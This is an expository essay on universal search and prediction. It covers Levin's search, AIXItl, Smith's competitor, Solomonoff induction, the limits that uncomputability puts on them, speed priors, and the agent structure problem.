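Three processes share the computer. One uses 10% of the time to go through all proofs in a formal system, and it keeps each program that provably gives the same answers as p* within a provable time limit. Another 10% goes on calculating those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

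$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $t_p(x)$ is the time limit for p and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The factor of 5 is the same for all programs, however long. The exponential cost has moved into the constants, and $c_p$ grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's estimate of $c_p$ exceeds 10^300 steps. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes Levin's own remark on such numbers: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

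Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers (matrices), which takes about 2n³ steps by the textbook method. If a much faster method exists and has a proof, his algorithm will match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even if nobody knows the method. He thought Levin's search could not do the same, because checking a product seemed to take as long as computing it by the best known method. Warren D. Smith (2006) objected in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)* that a randomised check takes only about n² steps and rarely misses an error, so Levin's search would work here too.

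The need for an exact specification is a serious restriction when searching for agents. Hutter concedes that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Someone who wants a capable agent usually has a test it should pass, and no slow but perfect version to start from.

### AIXItl

Levin's search also requires that solutions can be checked quickly, and Hutter notes that learning from rewards is not a problem of this kind. He therefore designed AIXItl for agents. It is a computable relative of AIXI that competes with every policy that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per action.

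In each round, every candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the total reward to come. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. Without a safeguard, a program that always printed an enormous number would always be chosen. Before the first round, AIXItl therefore searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs whose ratings provably never exceed the expected reward under the universal prior. No program can compute this expected reward exactly, but programs can approximate it from below, so with enough time a rating can come arbitrarily close to it while provably never exceeding it.

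Hutter lets the winner change from round to round. Programs that lost earlier still receive the actual history, including actions they would not have chosen, and may win later. Length serves only as a cut-off, so a 20-bit program has no advantage over a 100-bit program if both are within the limit. The preference for simplicity comes from the expected reward, which is an average over environments that gives simpler ones more weight.

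AIXItl guarantees that no program within the length and time limits can justify a higher rating than the one it chooses. This guarantee does not cover programs that act very well but have no provable estimate of their own success. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* states that the set-up time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and that each later round takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps. With programs limited to 100 bits and a million steps, AIXItl would therefore need 40 billion years for every action, while Levin's search needs that long only once.

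Commenters on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark's post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed over whether this kind of search is more than brute force. A critic argued that it is just brute force and that Hutter's proof is close to a tautology, since nothing can beat trying everything when the problem has no known structure. A defender called AIXItl "a true self-optimizing search" and said no human mind could be better at solving general problems.

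The critic is right about the amount of computation. AIXItl runs all the surviving programs at every step, and Hutter himself compares the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare. But the proof does not assume that problems lack structure, because the universal prior favours simple environments, and the candidate programs may themselves learn and plan in clever ways. The defender's comparison with people ignores how much more time AIXItl needs. As Squark replied, AIXItl can match a program that emulates a brain, but it runs slower by a factor of 2 to the power of that program's length.

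### Smith's universal competitor

Smith arrived at similar ideas in 2006 before he learned of Hutter's work. His intelligence test consists of two programs. A problem generator uses random bits to produce an endless series of problems, each with some secret data, and a solution checker uses the secret data to score the answers. The generator might multiply the primes 97 and 101 and produce the problem of finding a factor of 9,797. The entity under test may try any number of answers to each problem, but only the last one counts. Scores accumulate over time, so speed also matters. Both programs must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of their input.

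Smith proved that one program can eventually match any polynomial-time competitor on every such test, using at most a constant factor more computing time. The theorem does not guarantee a good absolute score. If the N-th problem awards one point for correctly guessing N fresh coin tosses, no program's expected total exceeds one point, however long the test lasts.

The program works as follows.

1. It lists all polynomial-time programs. Each has a built-in countdown that stops it after a set number of steps, so the list contains no endless loops.
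2. After each problem, it adds one more candidate from the list, runs the candidates on the past problems and estimates what each would have scored.
3. It answers the next problem with the candidate that has the best past score. Half of the computing time goes to this candidate and the other half to the search.

Smith points out that the code for all this is short and easy to write in a language such as C. As with the policy that tries all programs, a short program can match much longer ones by searching for them.

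The proof is only a sketch with a gap, and it applies only when the generator does not react to the answers. Then all candidates would have faced the same past problems, and the program can replay them. In chess, a different move leads to a different game, so the record does not show how another candidate would have done. The theorem therefore does not cover agents whose actions change their environment.

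The last step has a gap. Smith asserts that the program will eventually find the right competitor, or something as good, and stay with it forever. He appeals to the law of large numbers, but applies it only to the candidates' own random choices. This gives a reliable estimate of what each candidate would have scored in the past, but does not show that the best past scorer will continue to do well. A candidate might answer perfectly up to problem m and then print nonsense, and as new candidates keep arriving, another one like it might always be in the lead. Listing programs by length gives some protection, because for most values of m the list reaches such a program only after problem m, when the nonsense already lowers its score. But Smith does not make this argument, and it would need its own proof.

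If the scores have an upper limit, a standard fix is to choose among the candidates at random, favouring those with better past scores. This method, from prediction with expert advice, has a relative guarantee much like the one for mixtures. Some version of Smith's theorem is therefore probably true, but his sketch does not prove the one he states.

### Whether the exponential cost is avoidable

Smith's program takes time proportional to $2^l$ to match a competitor of $l$ bits. *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) estimates that the biological blueprint for human intelligence takes up 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the model. The full version gives an estimate about fifty times as large. Even for 6 kilobytes, $2^l$ has more than 14,000 digits.

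He argues that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. In a cipher like AES, the widely used encryption standard, a key of N bits in effect selects one of $2^N$ encryption programs, and anyone with samples of plain text and the matching encrypted text can test a guess. A general method that found the best N-bit program in far fewer than $2^N$ steps would also find the key and break the cipher. Cryptographers believe breaking it that quickly is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

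The argument provides little information about typical cases. Cipher designers make a nearly correct key as useless as any other wrong one, whereas a nearly correct chess program still wins games, and a searcher can improve on it. Smith accepts that progress is possible in good cases. He also shows that a search through certain simple programs without loops can take constant average time per program by changing a small part of the program and recalculating only what depends on that part. This reduces the running time per program but not the number of programs.

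Squark goes further and conjectures that finding the program with the highest intelligence takes time exponential in its length. If so, people could not feasibly design a human-level agent from scratch and would have to copy the difficult parts from the brain. Evolution would have succeeded only through extreme luck, which happens somewhere in an infinite universe. Squark supports the conjecture with analogies to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

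Several commenters replied that a builder needs only a good enough program, not the best one, and that many problems with no known fast exact method have good approximate ones. Squark agreed that this was possible, but thought the human brain's heuristics were too particular for anyone to invent independently. Squark named proving mathematical theorems as an example of creative work beyond the narrow AI of the time. Trained AI systems that nobody copied from a brain now prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, which is strong evidence against the practical conclusion. The conjecture could still be true of the best program of a given length.

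### Learning where to look

If useful programs share parts, a search can do better than one that follows a fixed order. Solomonoff proposed replacing the fixed weights with a "guiding probability distribution" that changes with experience. At first, wherever a program could continue with any of k symbols, each has probability 1/k. After solving each problem, the system raises the probability of the symbols and combinations that occur in solutions.

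Levin's search works with any such distribution, and finds a solution of probability P in about t/P steps. Solomonoff gives an example in which each trial takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10^−16, so the search takes 10^10 seconds, or over 300 years. If regularities in earlier solutions allow a code half as long for the new one, 27 bits instead of 53, its probability rises to 10^−8 and the search takes 100 seconds. Solomonoff guessed the halving from how well text compressors do on a file of program code.

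Any set of weights corresponds to a code, so each update amounts to changing the reference machine. The search still runs from short programs to long ones, but in a language where whatever proved useful before has a short code.

This makes the order of the problems important. Solomonoff uses t/P to measure how big a step each new problem is for the system. A teacher can start from a hard problem with a known solution, break the solution into parts, find easier problems that these parts solve, and present the easier problems first. Solomonoff also recommends keeping several solutions to each problem, because parts of an inferior one may be useful later.

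Learning from earlier problems can also slow down the search on the next one, as it could in an earlier system of Schmidhuber's that raised the probability of programs that had worked. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver limits this slowdown by spending half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half on fresh programs. New programs can copy and edit old solutions, and the first part of a program can change the probabilities for the rest of it, so the system also searches for better ways to search. Schmidhuber calculates that the solver is at most about eight times slower than an ideal search in which no program gets more than its fair share of time.

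Schmidhuber tested it on 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 were to print k 1s followed by k 2s, for k up to 30, and took about a third of a day on a personal computer. The other 30 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days the system had found a program that solved every version up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. Reusing code from the earlier tasks made this search about 1,000 times faster, equivalent to shortening the program by 10 bits. Schmidhuber had chosen the earlier tasks to teach recursion, which the puzzle also requires, and the programming language included instructions for recursion. The result shows that the method can transfer knowledge between carefully matched tasks.

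Large language models are much richer guiding distributions. Solomonoff wanted the probability of the next symbol to depend on both the problem and the part of the program already written, and a model trained on large amounts of code gives such a probability. It may produce a working program within a few attempts, even if that program would be thousands of bits long on a simple reference machine. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs, automatically runs and scores the modified programs, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

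This approach gives up Levin's guarantee that every program gets some share of the time. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), Barber, Young and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, propose rules for small grid puzzles, then weighted each rule by its brevity and its fit to the examples. They note that no weighting can recover a rule the model never proposes. The experiment had only three trials, too few to settle whether the weighting is useful.

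Reserving half the computing time for Levin's search would restore the guarantee and at most double the time the model-led search takes. But the reserved half would need 80 billion years to find a 100-bit solution that the model never proposes.

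## What cannot be computed, and how complex a computable predictor must be

Running all programs in parallel eventually finds one that passes a finite test, if such a program exists. One always exists when the test is a list of questions with known answers, because a program can store the answers. But even with unlimited time, a searcher cannot, in general, confirm that the program found is the shortest one that passes.

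### The halting problem

Suppose the search has found a 60-bit program that passes. Most of the shorter programs have stopped and failed, but some are still running. Any of these may be stuck in a loop, or may eventually print the right answers. To rule one out, the searcher has to know that it will never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

In modern terms, assume that a program H takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program stops on that input. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If p stops, D loops forever, and otherwise D stops. Suppose D is given its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops forever, and if H reports that D never stops, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

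With a time limit of $T$ steps per program, a searcher can run every program of up to $l$ bits in about $2^{l+1} \cdot T$ steps and find the shortest one that passes within the limit. This is a different question from which program is the shortest to pass with no time limit. The same search would answer that original question for programs of up to $l$ bits if $T$ were at least the running time of the slowest such program that ever stops. But no computable function of $l$ always gives a large enough $T$, because if one did, anyone could decide whether a program stops by running it for that long.

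The searcher is missing only one number, the count of programs shorter than 60 bits that eventually complete the test. If it knew this number, it could stop once that many programs had completed the test, since the rest never will. The number has at most 60 bits, but no program can compute it for every test and every length.

### Why no program computes K

If the test is to print a given string x, the shortest program that passes has length K(x). A general method for certifying shortest programs would therefore compute K, and an old paradox shows why no such method can exist. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words" names that number in eleven words.

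K, the length of a string's shortest program, is uncomputable. If some program computed K, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than n bits. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. The second program consists of the program for K, some fixed instructions and the number n. With the prefix-free code in Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, n takes at most about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + 1$ bits, which is 30 bits for a million. If everything else takes 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,030 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

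The length of the shortest program found so far is an upper bound on K(x). This bound eventually falls to K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

Gregory Chaitin applied the same construction to mathematical proofs. Given a consistent formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, a program can search its proofs until it finds one of a statement "K(x) > n" for some particular x, and then print that x. The program's length is a constant that depends on the formal system, plus the few bits needed to specify n. If n is much larger than the constant, the program is shorter than n bits, so finding such a proof would make it print a string that the system had proved to have no program that short. The program's run would refute the statement, so the system would be inconsistent. Each consistent system therefore has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any particular string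 has complexity greater than L.

Yet nearly all long strings have a complexity above the limit L. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the result almost certainly has a complexity of more than 999,900 bits, since fewer than one string in $2^{100}$ falls short of that. But if L is less than 999,900, the system contains no proof that the result is this complex.

The same limit applies to any finite test that a program can mark. A program can pass such a test by running all programs on it in parallel until one passes, then imitating that one. The length of this searching program is a constant plus the length of the shortest description of the test. A proof that passing requires more than n bits would therefore prove that the test has a complexity of more than n bits minus that constant, and Chaitin's result rules out such a proof for large n. Beyond a certain length, nobody can prove that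 a program is the shortest one to pass a test, even if it is.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Uncomputable quantities differ in how well a program can approximate them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several levels. At the strongest level, a program can calculate the quantity to any requested precision. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing estimates that approach the true value, without indicating how far they are from it. It is limit-computable if the estimates approach the true value but may rise or fall along the way.

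The universal prior M is lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains how to estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-l}$ each time a program of l bits finishes printing x. The estimate never exceeds M(x). The error is the total weight of the programs that will print x but have not yet done so, and no program can calculate that in general.

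Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself because they are ratios. Suppose the programs that have printed x so far have a total weight of 8/1024, and those that then printed a 1 account for 6/1024. The estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. If a slow 7-bit program now finishes printing x and continues with a 0, it adds 8/1024 to the total and the estimate drops to 37.5%, though another slow program could raise it again.

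Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, we could use it to construct a computable sequence that M keeps predicting wrongly. We start by writing 1s. M learns this pattern, so its probability for another 1 eventually exceeds 1/2, and the rising estimates eventually exceed 1/2 too. When they do, we write a 0, then return to writing 1s and repeat the process. M therefore gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. This is impossible, because M's predictions converge to the right answers on every computable sequence. The proof does not work for estimates that may fall again, because an estimate above 1/2 would not guarantee that the true probability is above 1/2.

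M also includes programs that print x and then get stuck. Excluding them makes the prior harder to compute, because no finite observation can confirm that a program will go on printing forever. Leike and Hutter showed that for some reference machines, the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

### Which versions of AIXI are limit-computable

No version of AIXI is computable on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* with an environment designed against the agent. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment could run that program and give no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. After the agent's first deviation, the environment would give the maximum reward of 1 in every round.

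This environment is computable, so it has positive weight w in AIXI's prior. AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions converge to the truth, so the future reward it expects tends to zero and eventually falls below w. But deviating would bring full reward in an environment of weight w, so the expected reward from deviating is at least w. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

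Leike and Hutter mainly asked whether AIXI is at least limit-computable. They regard this as a minimum requirement for an ideal, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond that level. The results depend on how AIXI is defined and on whether it must choose the best action or only one whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The table gives the levels they proved sufficient. A "halting oracle" is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program stops.

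| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, which never ends | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI with a fixed last round | limit-computable with a halting oracle | limit-computable |
| AIXI with an endless future, original definition | one level higher | limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI with an endless future, revised definition | limit-computable with a halting oracle | limit-computable |

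Exact optimality is harder because two actions can have equal values. The estimates of both values keep changing, and no finite calculation shows that the values are equal. An agent that accepts a margin of ε can choose either action.

Another problem with the original definition for an endless future is that it counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, although M includes environment programs that get stuck. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other brings a tiny reward and then nothing, forever. An agent using the original definition chooses the tiny reward. Their revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the larger one. The revision also makes it possible to approximate near-optimal AIXI.

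They state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this only for the original definition with an endless future, and only on specially constructed reference machines. For AIXI with a fixed last round, as in the formula given earlier, their results leave open whether exactly optimal behaviour is limit-computable.

Later work has extended these results without making AIXI computable. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define the value of a policy using the Choquet integral, a different kind of average that can handle probabilities that do not add up to 1. With suitable rewards, this value is lower semicomputable. They note that this does not directly improve the result for AIXI, which needed only limit-computable values, but it can help show that AIXItl converges to AIXI.

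Wyeth and colleagues study agents that predict one another. AIXI considers only environments at a lower level of uncomputability than its own, so a world that contains a second AIXI may not be among its hypotheses. They use a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves query it. A program could query the oracle about whether its own next output will be heads or tails and then output the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. A reflective oracle can avoid this by answering at random. If it outputs heads or tails with equal probability, so does the program, and the answer is consistent.

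This gives a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. All of this is limit-computable, so agents that predict each other can still be approximated. Meulemans and colleagues build on the same device for their self-predicting agents.

### A sequence that defeats each predictor

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was supposed to give a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

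Legg's version of the argument measures how complex the troublesome pattern is. Take any computable predictor p that guesses the next bit from the bits so far. Run p on the empty sequence and write down the opposite of its guess. Then run p on that bit, write down the opposite again, and continue in the same way. The predictor is wrong at every step. The program that generates the sequence consists of p and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so

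$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

where ω is the sequence and c is a constant that does not depend on p.

The sequence may be very easy for another predictor. If p always guesses 0, the sequence is all 1s. If p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010 and so on. A predictor that gives probabilities can also be made to do no better than chance, because the sequence can always continue with a bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2.

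M escapes this construction only because it is uncomputable. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that the escape is only partial. M is a lower semicomputable prior that dominates all lower semicomputable priors, whereas no computable prior dominates all computable ones. But the predictions derived from M are not themselves lower semicomputable, as the sequence of 1s with occasional 0s shows. Allowing all limit-computable predictors does not help, because Putnam's original argument then works again with a halting oracle. Sterkenburg notes that the same two arguments rule out a universal predictor at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

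### How long a powerful predictor must be

By Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, the program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and then contains only 0s. Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder.

Suppose p learns all sequences of complexity up to n. By the argument above, there is a sequence ω that p never predicts correctly, with K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c. Since p does not learn ω, the complexity of ω must be greater than n. Therefore

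$$K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more.

Legg also constructed a predictor that almost reaches this limit. It has a number h built in, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. To predict the next bit after k bits of data, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from a program whose output matches the data, using a fixed order to choose if several match. Programs that print only finitely many bits may be among these h at first, but once k is large enough, the h programs are exactly those that print forever. By then they include the program that generates the data, and eventually every program that prints a different sequence is ruled out.

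Since h is less than $2^{n+1}$, it takes at most about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits to write down, and the rest of the predictor has a nearly constant length. For n = 1,000, this comes to 1,021 bits plus a constant. Given both the upper and lower bounds, the simplest predictor for all sequences of complexity up to n has complexity between about n and n + O(log n).

Nearly all of these bits are needed for h, which is the same kind of number that would certify a shortest program. If the stored value of h is too high, the predictor eventually ends up waiting forever for a program that will never print another bit. If it is too low, the predictor may stop waiting before the right program has printed anything. Almost all of the predictor's length is therefore information about which programs get stuck, and very little of it is technique for finding patterns.

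There are also single sequences that no short predictor can learn. To construct one, Legg considers a meta-predictor that runs all predictors shorter than n bits and always makes the same prediction as the one with the fewest mistakes so far. He then takes the sequence that contradicts the meta-predictor at every step. Each step adds a mistake to the predictor that had the fewest, and because there are finitely many predictors, every one of them makes infinitely many mistakes. The sequence has a complexity of at most n + O(log n).

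Legg's last theorem resembles Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent and sufficiently strong formal system, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, the system cannot prove that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor. The predictor's complexity would then be only about log n, well below the required n. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable systems. He concludes that research on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same holds for research on agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict those rewards.

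### Short programs that learn slowly

These results are compatible with short search programs, such as Smith's, that eventually match much longer competitors, once we account for running time. Legg's own paper describes a single predictor of constant length that learns every sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, produces the n-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. After n bits of data, the predictor runs each program of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It finds the first one, in a fixed order, that matches the data and has printed a further bit, and predicts that bit.

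Any other computable function, including $2^{2^n}$, could replace the limit of $2^n$. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore extremely slow to compute, and nobody is likely to encounter one in practice. This also weakens Legg's conclusion about mathematical research. Powerful predictors are beyond proof only if they must also learn these slow sequences, and his own proof about the short predictor shows mathematically that a very general method works.

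The short predictor is far too slow to use, because each prediction takes up to $4^{n+1}$ steps after n bits of data. At 10^18 steps a second, a prediction can take about five seconds after 30 bits and 160,000 years after 50. To learn a sequence generated by a 100-bit program, the predictor must read at least 100 bits, and by then each prediction can take more than 10^60 steps.

Putnam's argument still applies to this predictor. The sequence that contradicts it takes longer to compute than its guesses, so that sequence lies outside the class the predictor learns. More generally, if a predictor takes t steps per guess, a program can generate the first n bits of its worst sequence in little more than n · t steps. Legg notes that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include time, as long as reversing one bit adds little complexity. A predictor can make up for a short program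 with a long running time, but it cannot learn every sequence computable in slightly more time than it uses.

If the shortest predictor that passes a test has 300 bits, Legg's theorem implies that a program of about 300 bits plus a constant can generate a sequence on which the predictor always fails. Such a sequence could matter in a contest, where an opponent might have a copy of the predictor and a little more computing time. There is no particular reason to expect one in other settings.

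The theorem does not show that a short program must be weak in practice. A 300-bit program may contain a universal search or a trick that works only on the test. Without a time limit, a general search-and-imitate program passes every finite test that can be passed. If the test has a short description but its answers are hard to compress, the shortest passing program may well be such a search program. A strict time limit would rule out the search program, and the shortest program that still passes might then be longer and already contain a fast method.

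### Priors that penalise slow programs

M gives a program the same weight whether it takes a second or a trillion years. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed reducing the weights of slow programs. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) study a variant in which each program's weight is divided by its running time:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

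Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. As in Levin's search, doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program.

Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the prior computable. By Kraft's inequality, all programs that take more than t steps contribute at most 1/t to S(x) in total. So after running every program for t steps, we know S(x) to within 1/t. We have no such error bound for M.

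The calculation is still extremely slow. A string of n bits may have a probability of around $2^{-n}$, so a useful estimate can require t to be about $2^n$. In t steps a program can read up to t bits, so there may be $2^t$ programs to run. For ten bits of data, t would be about 1,024, and this direct method could require running $2^{1024}$ programs, a number with 309 digits. Filan and colleagues prove that their prior is computable in doubly exponential time, and in exponential time on sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time.

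They also prove that the prior is not computable in polynomial time. This follows from Putnam's argument. If the prior were computable in polynomial time, the sequence that contradicts its predictions would be too. But the prior learns every sequence computable in polynomial time, so it would have to learn this one, which is impossible. More generally, the prior can predict data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

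For such fast sources, the speed prior's guarantee is hardly worse than M's. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints n bits in n² steps. By the relative guarantee for mixtures, M's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. The speed prior's is at most $1{,}000 + 2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 1,040 after a million bits of data. If the program needed $2^n$ steps, the speed prior's bound would be 1,000 + n bits, which is useless because assigning probability 1/2 to every bit loses only n bits.

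Whether to accept this restriction depends on what kind of processes produce the data. A talk on the speed prior published by Serious Science argues that no physical evidence rules out a finite program that computes the entire history of the universe. If that program runs on limited resources, histories that take a long time to compute should be improbable. This supports the speed prior only if the universe is in fact computed this way, which mathematics cannot establish.

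### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's theory object that M depends on the choice of reference machine and that no one can compute it. Defenders reply that the predictions of different versions of M converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth argues that these replies undermine each other, because computable approximations do not always converge.

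The exact versions converge because each one dominates every computable source. If a computable source produces the data, each version's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so they also converge to one another. No computable approximation can dominate every computable source, since Putnam's argument would then produce a contradiction. Anyone using an approximation therefore loses the guarantee of convergence, which was the reason the choice of machine seemed harmless.

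Two computable approximations can disagree forever. Let A be any computable approximation, and let ω be the sequence in which each next bit is one to which A gives probability at most 1/2. Let B be an equal mixture of A and a predictor that gives ω probability 1. B is also computable, and it corresponds to a reference machine on which the program for ω is very short. On ω, B soon gives each next bit a probability close to 1, while A never gives it more than 1/2.

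Continually improving the approximation, for instance by doubling the computing time after every bit, does not give a universal predictor that anyone can run. The estimate for any fixed string approaches M's value as the computing time grows, but each prediction has to be made after a finite time. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is itself a computable predictor and so cannot be universal. Without such a rule, the user cannot carry out the procedure.

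Another reply is that predictors should approximate M even though none can reach it, much as some philosophers defend standards of rationality that no human can fully meet. Sterkenburg finds this advice nearly empty because, for any computable prediction method, one can choose a reference machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation to M. The advice therefore gives no reason to prefer one practical method over another unless someone first justifies a particular machine. In Sterkenburg's view, justifying a machine would amount to arguing for particular assumptions about the data, and every computable learner needs such assumptions anyway.

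This criticism is convincing if the only aim is to approach M. It is weaker once we specify which sources matter and how much time they may take. Ordinary reference machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so speed priors on two such machines both learn to predict the sources that are estimable in polynomial time. On data from these sources, their average disagreement tends to zero. Neth's dilemma therefore does not arise for that class, but the user has to assume that the data come from a source in it. Some quantum systems may fall outside the class, because nobody knows a fast general way to calculate their probabilities on an ordinary computer.

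## What a performance test and a length limit select

A searcher who finds a program that passes a test usually wants to use it on other problems. Whether that works depends on how the program gets its answers. A program that models its surroundings and plans ahead might cope with a new situation, while one that returns stored replies almost certainly won't, even though the two can give identical answers throughout the test.

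In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked on LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. On its wiki page *Agent structure problem*, the research group Dovetail describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that if a system behaves like an agent, it probably has the structure of one.

### Altair's filter

John Wentworth sharpened the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He hopes to conclude that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a model of the world and a search process. The search process takes in a goal, returns a plan, and otherwise has no contact with the rest of the system. It need not try out every action. The model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise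 statement with a proof.

Wentworth gives no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. He allows a proof to use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but requires a disproof to work in all of them.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair tried to state the question mathematically. He uses "agent" more narrowly than usual, for a program with three parts. The first is a model of the world that starts uninformed and improves with each observation. The second is a planning module that generates possible actions and uses the model to predict their results. The third is a representation of values that determines which result the agent prefers.

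Altair runs every policy π in every environment of some class for t steps, and gives it a number perf(π, t) for its overall success. He then keeps only the policies that do well enough and are short enough:

$$\mathrm{POL}(t,r,n)=\{\pi : \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t)\ge r,\ \ \mathrm{len}(\pi)\le n\}$$

Here r is the required performance and n is the maximum length in bits. Policies must count as programs for this purpose, because a function from histories to actions has no internal parts to look for.

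If the length limit n is too small, no policy that performs well is left. Altair remarks that a ten-line program is limited in what it can do, so he requires n to be at least the length of some program that really is an agent, though nobody knows that length. The performance requirement r can also be too strict. A policy that outputs one bit per step has only $2^t$ possible action sequences in t steps, so there is a best achievable score, and any r above it excludes every policy. Altair therefore replaces r with δ, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal.

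He would like a theorem that assigns each program a degree of agent structure between 0, perhaps for a lookup table, and 1, for an ideal agent. For some function ε(t, δ, n), every policy that survives the filter would have a degree of at least 1 − ε, with ε shrinking as the test gets longer and the gap gets smaller. Someone could then use a program's length and record to calculate its minimum degree of agent structure.

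Nobody can prove this yet, because Altair has not defined the degree of agent structure, the measure of performance or the class of environments. He says the result is not even a conjecture. He lists quite different theorems that might be true instead, including that every policy with above-average performance has some agent structure, and that no program can decide whether a given program has agent structure. Wentworth would not accept the undecidability theorem as a disproof if it only covered arbitrary programs, since real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs.

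Wentworth's "very likely" also depends on how probability is assigned to the programs that pass. One natural way is to pick at random among all n-bit strings that pass. If the machine ignores whatever follows a finished program, this gives Solomonoff's weighting again. Strings that start with a 1,000-bit agent would then outnumber those that start with a 1,020-bit collection of tricks by about a million to one, so the conjecture amounts to a claim that agents are shorter, by enough bits, than the other programs that pass.

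### How a length limit removes tables

This claim looks safest when the comparison is with lookup tables. A complete table for binary observations doubles in size with every step and has more than a trillion entries after 40 steps. At one bit per entry, a one-megabyte limit excludes such a table at 23 steps. A program that models and plans stays the same length however long the test runs.

*When Does External Behaviour Imply Internal Structure?*, a post from the project that Altair led, gives another example: adding two numbers of up to ten digits. A table for this has $10^{20}$ entries, while the method children learn at school fits into a few lines of code. Some tables do compress well, but Altair answers that a compressed table is a different program, and that its structure includes whatever regularity made the compression possible.

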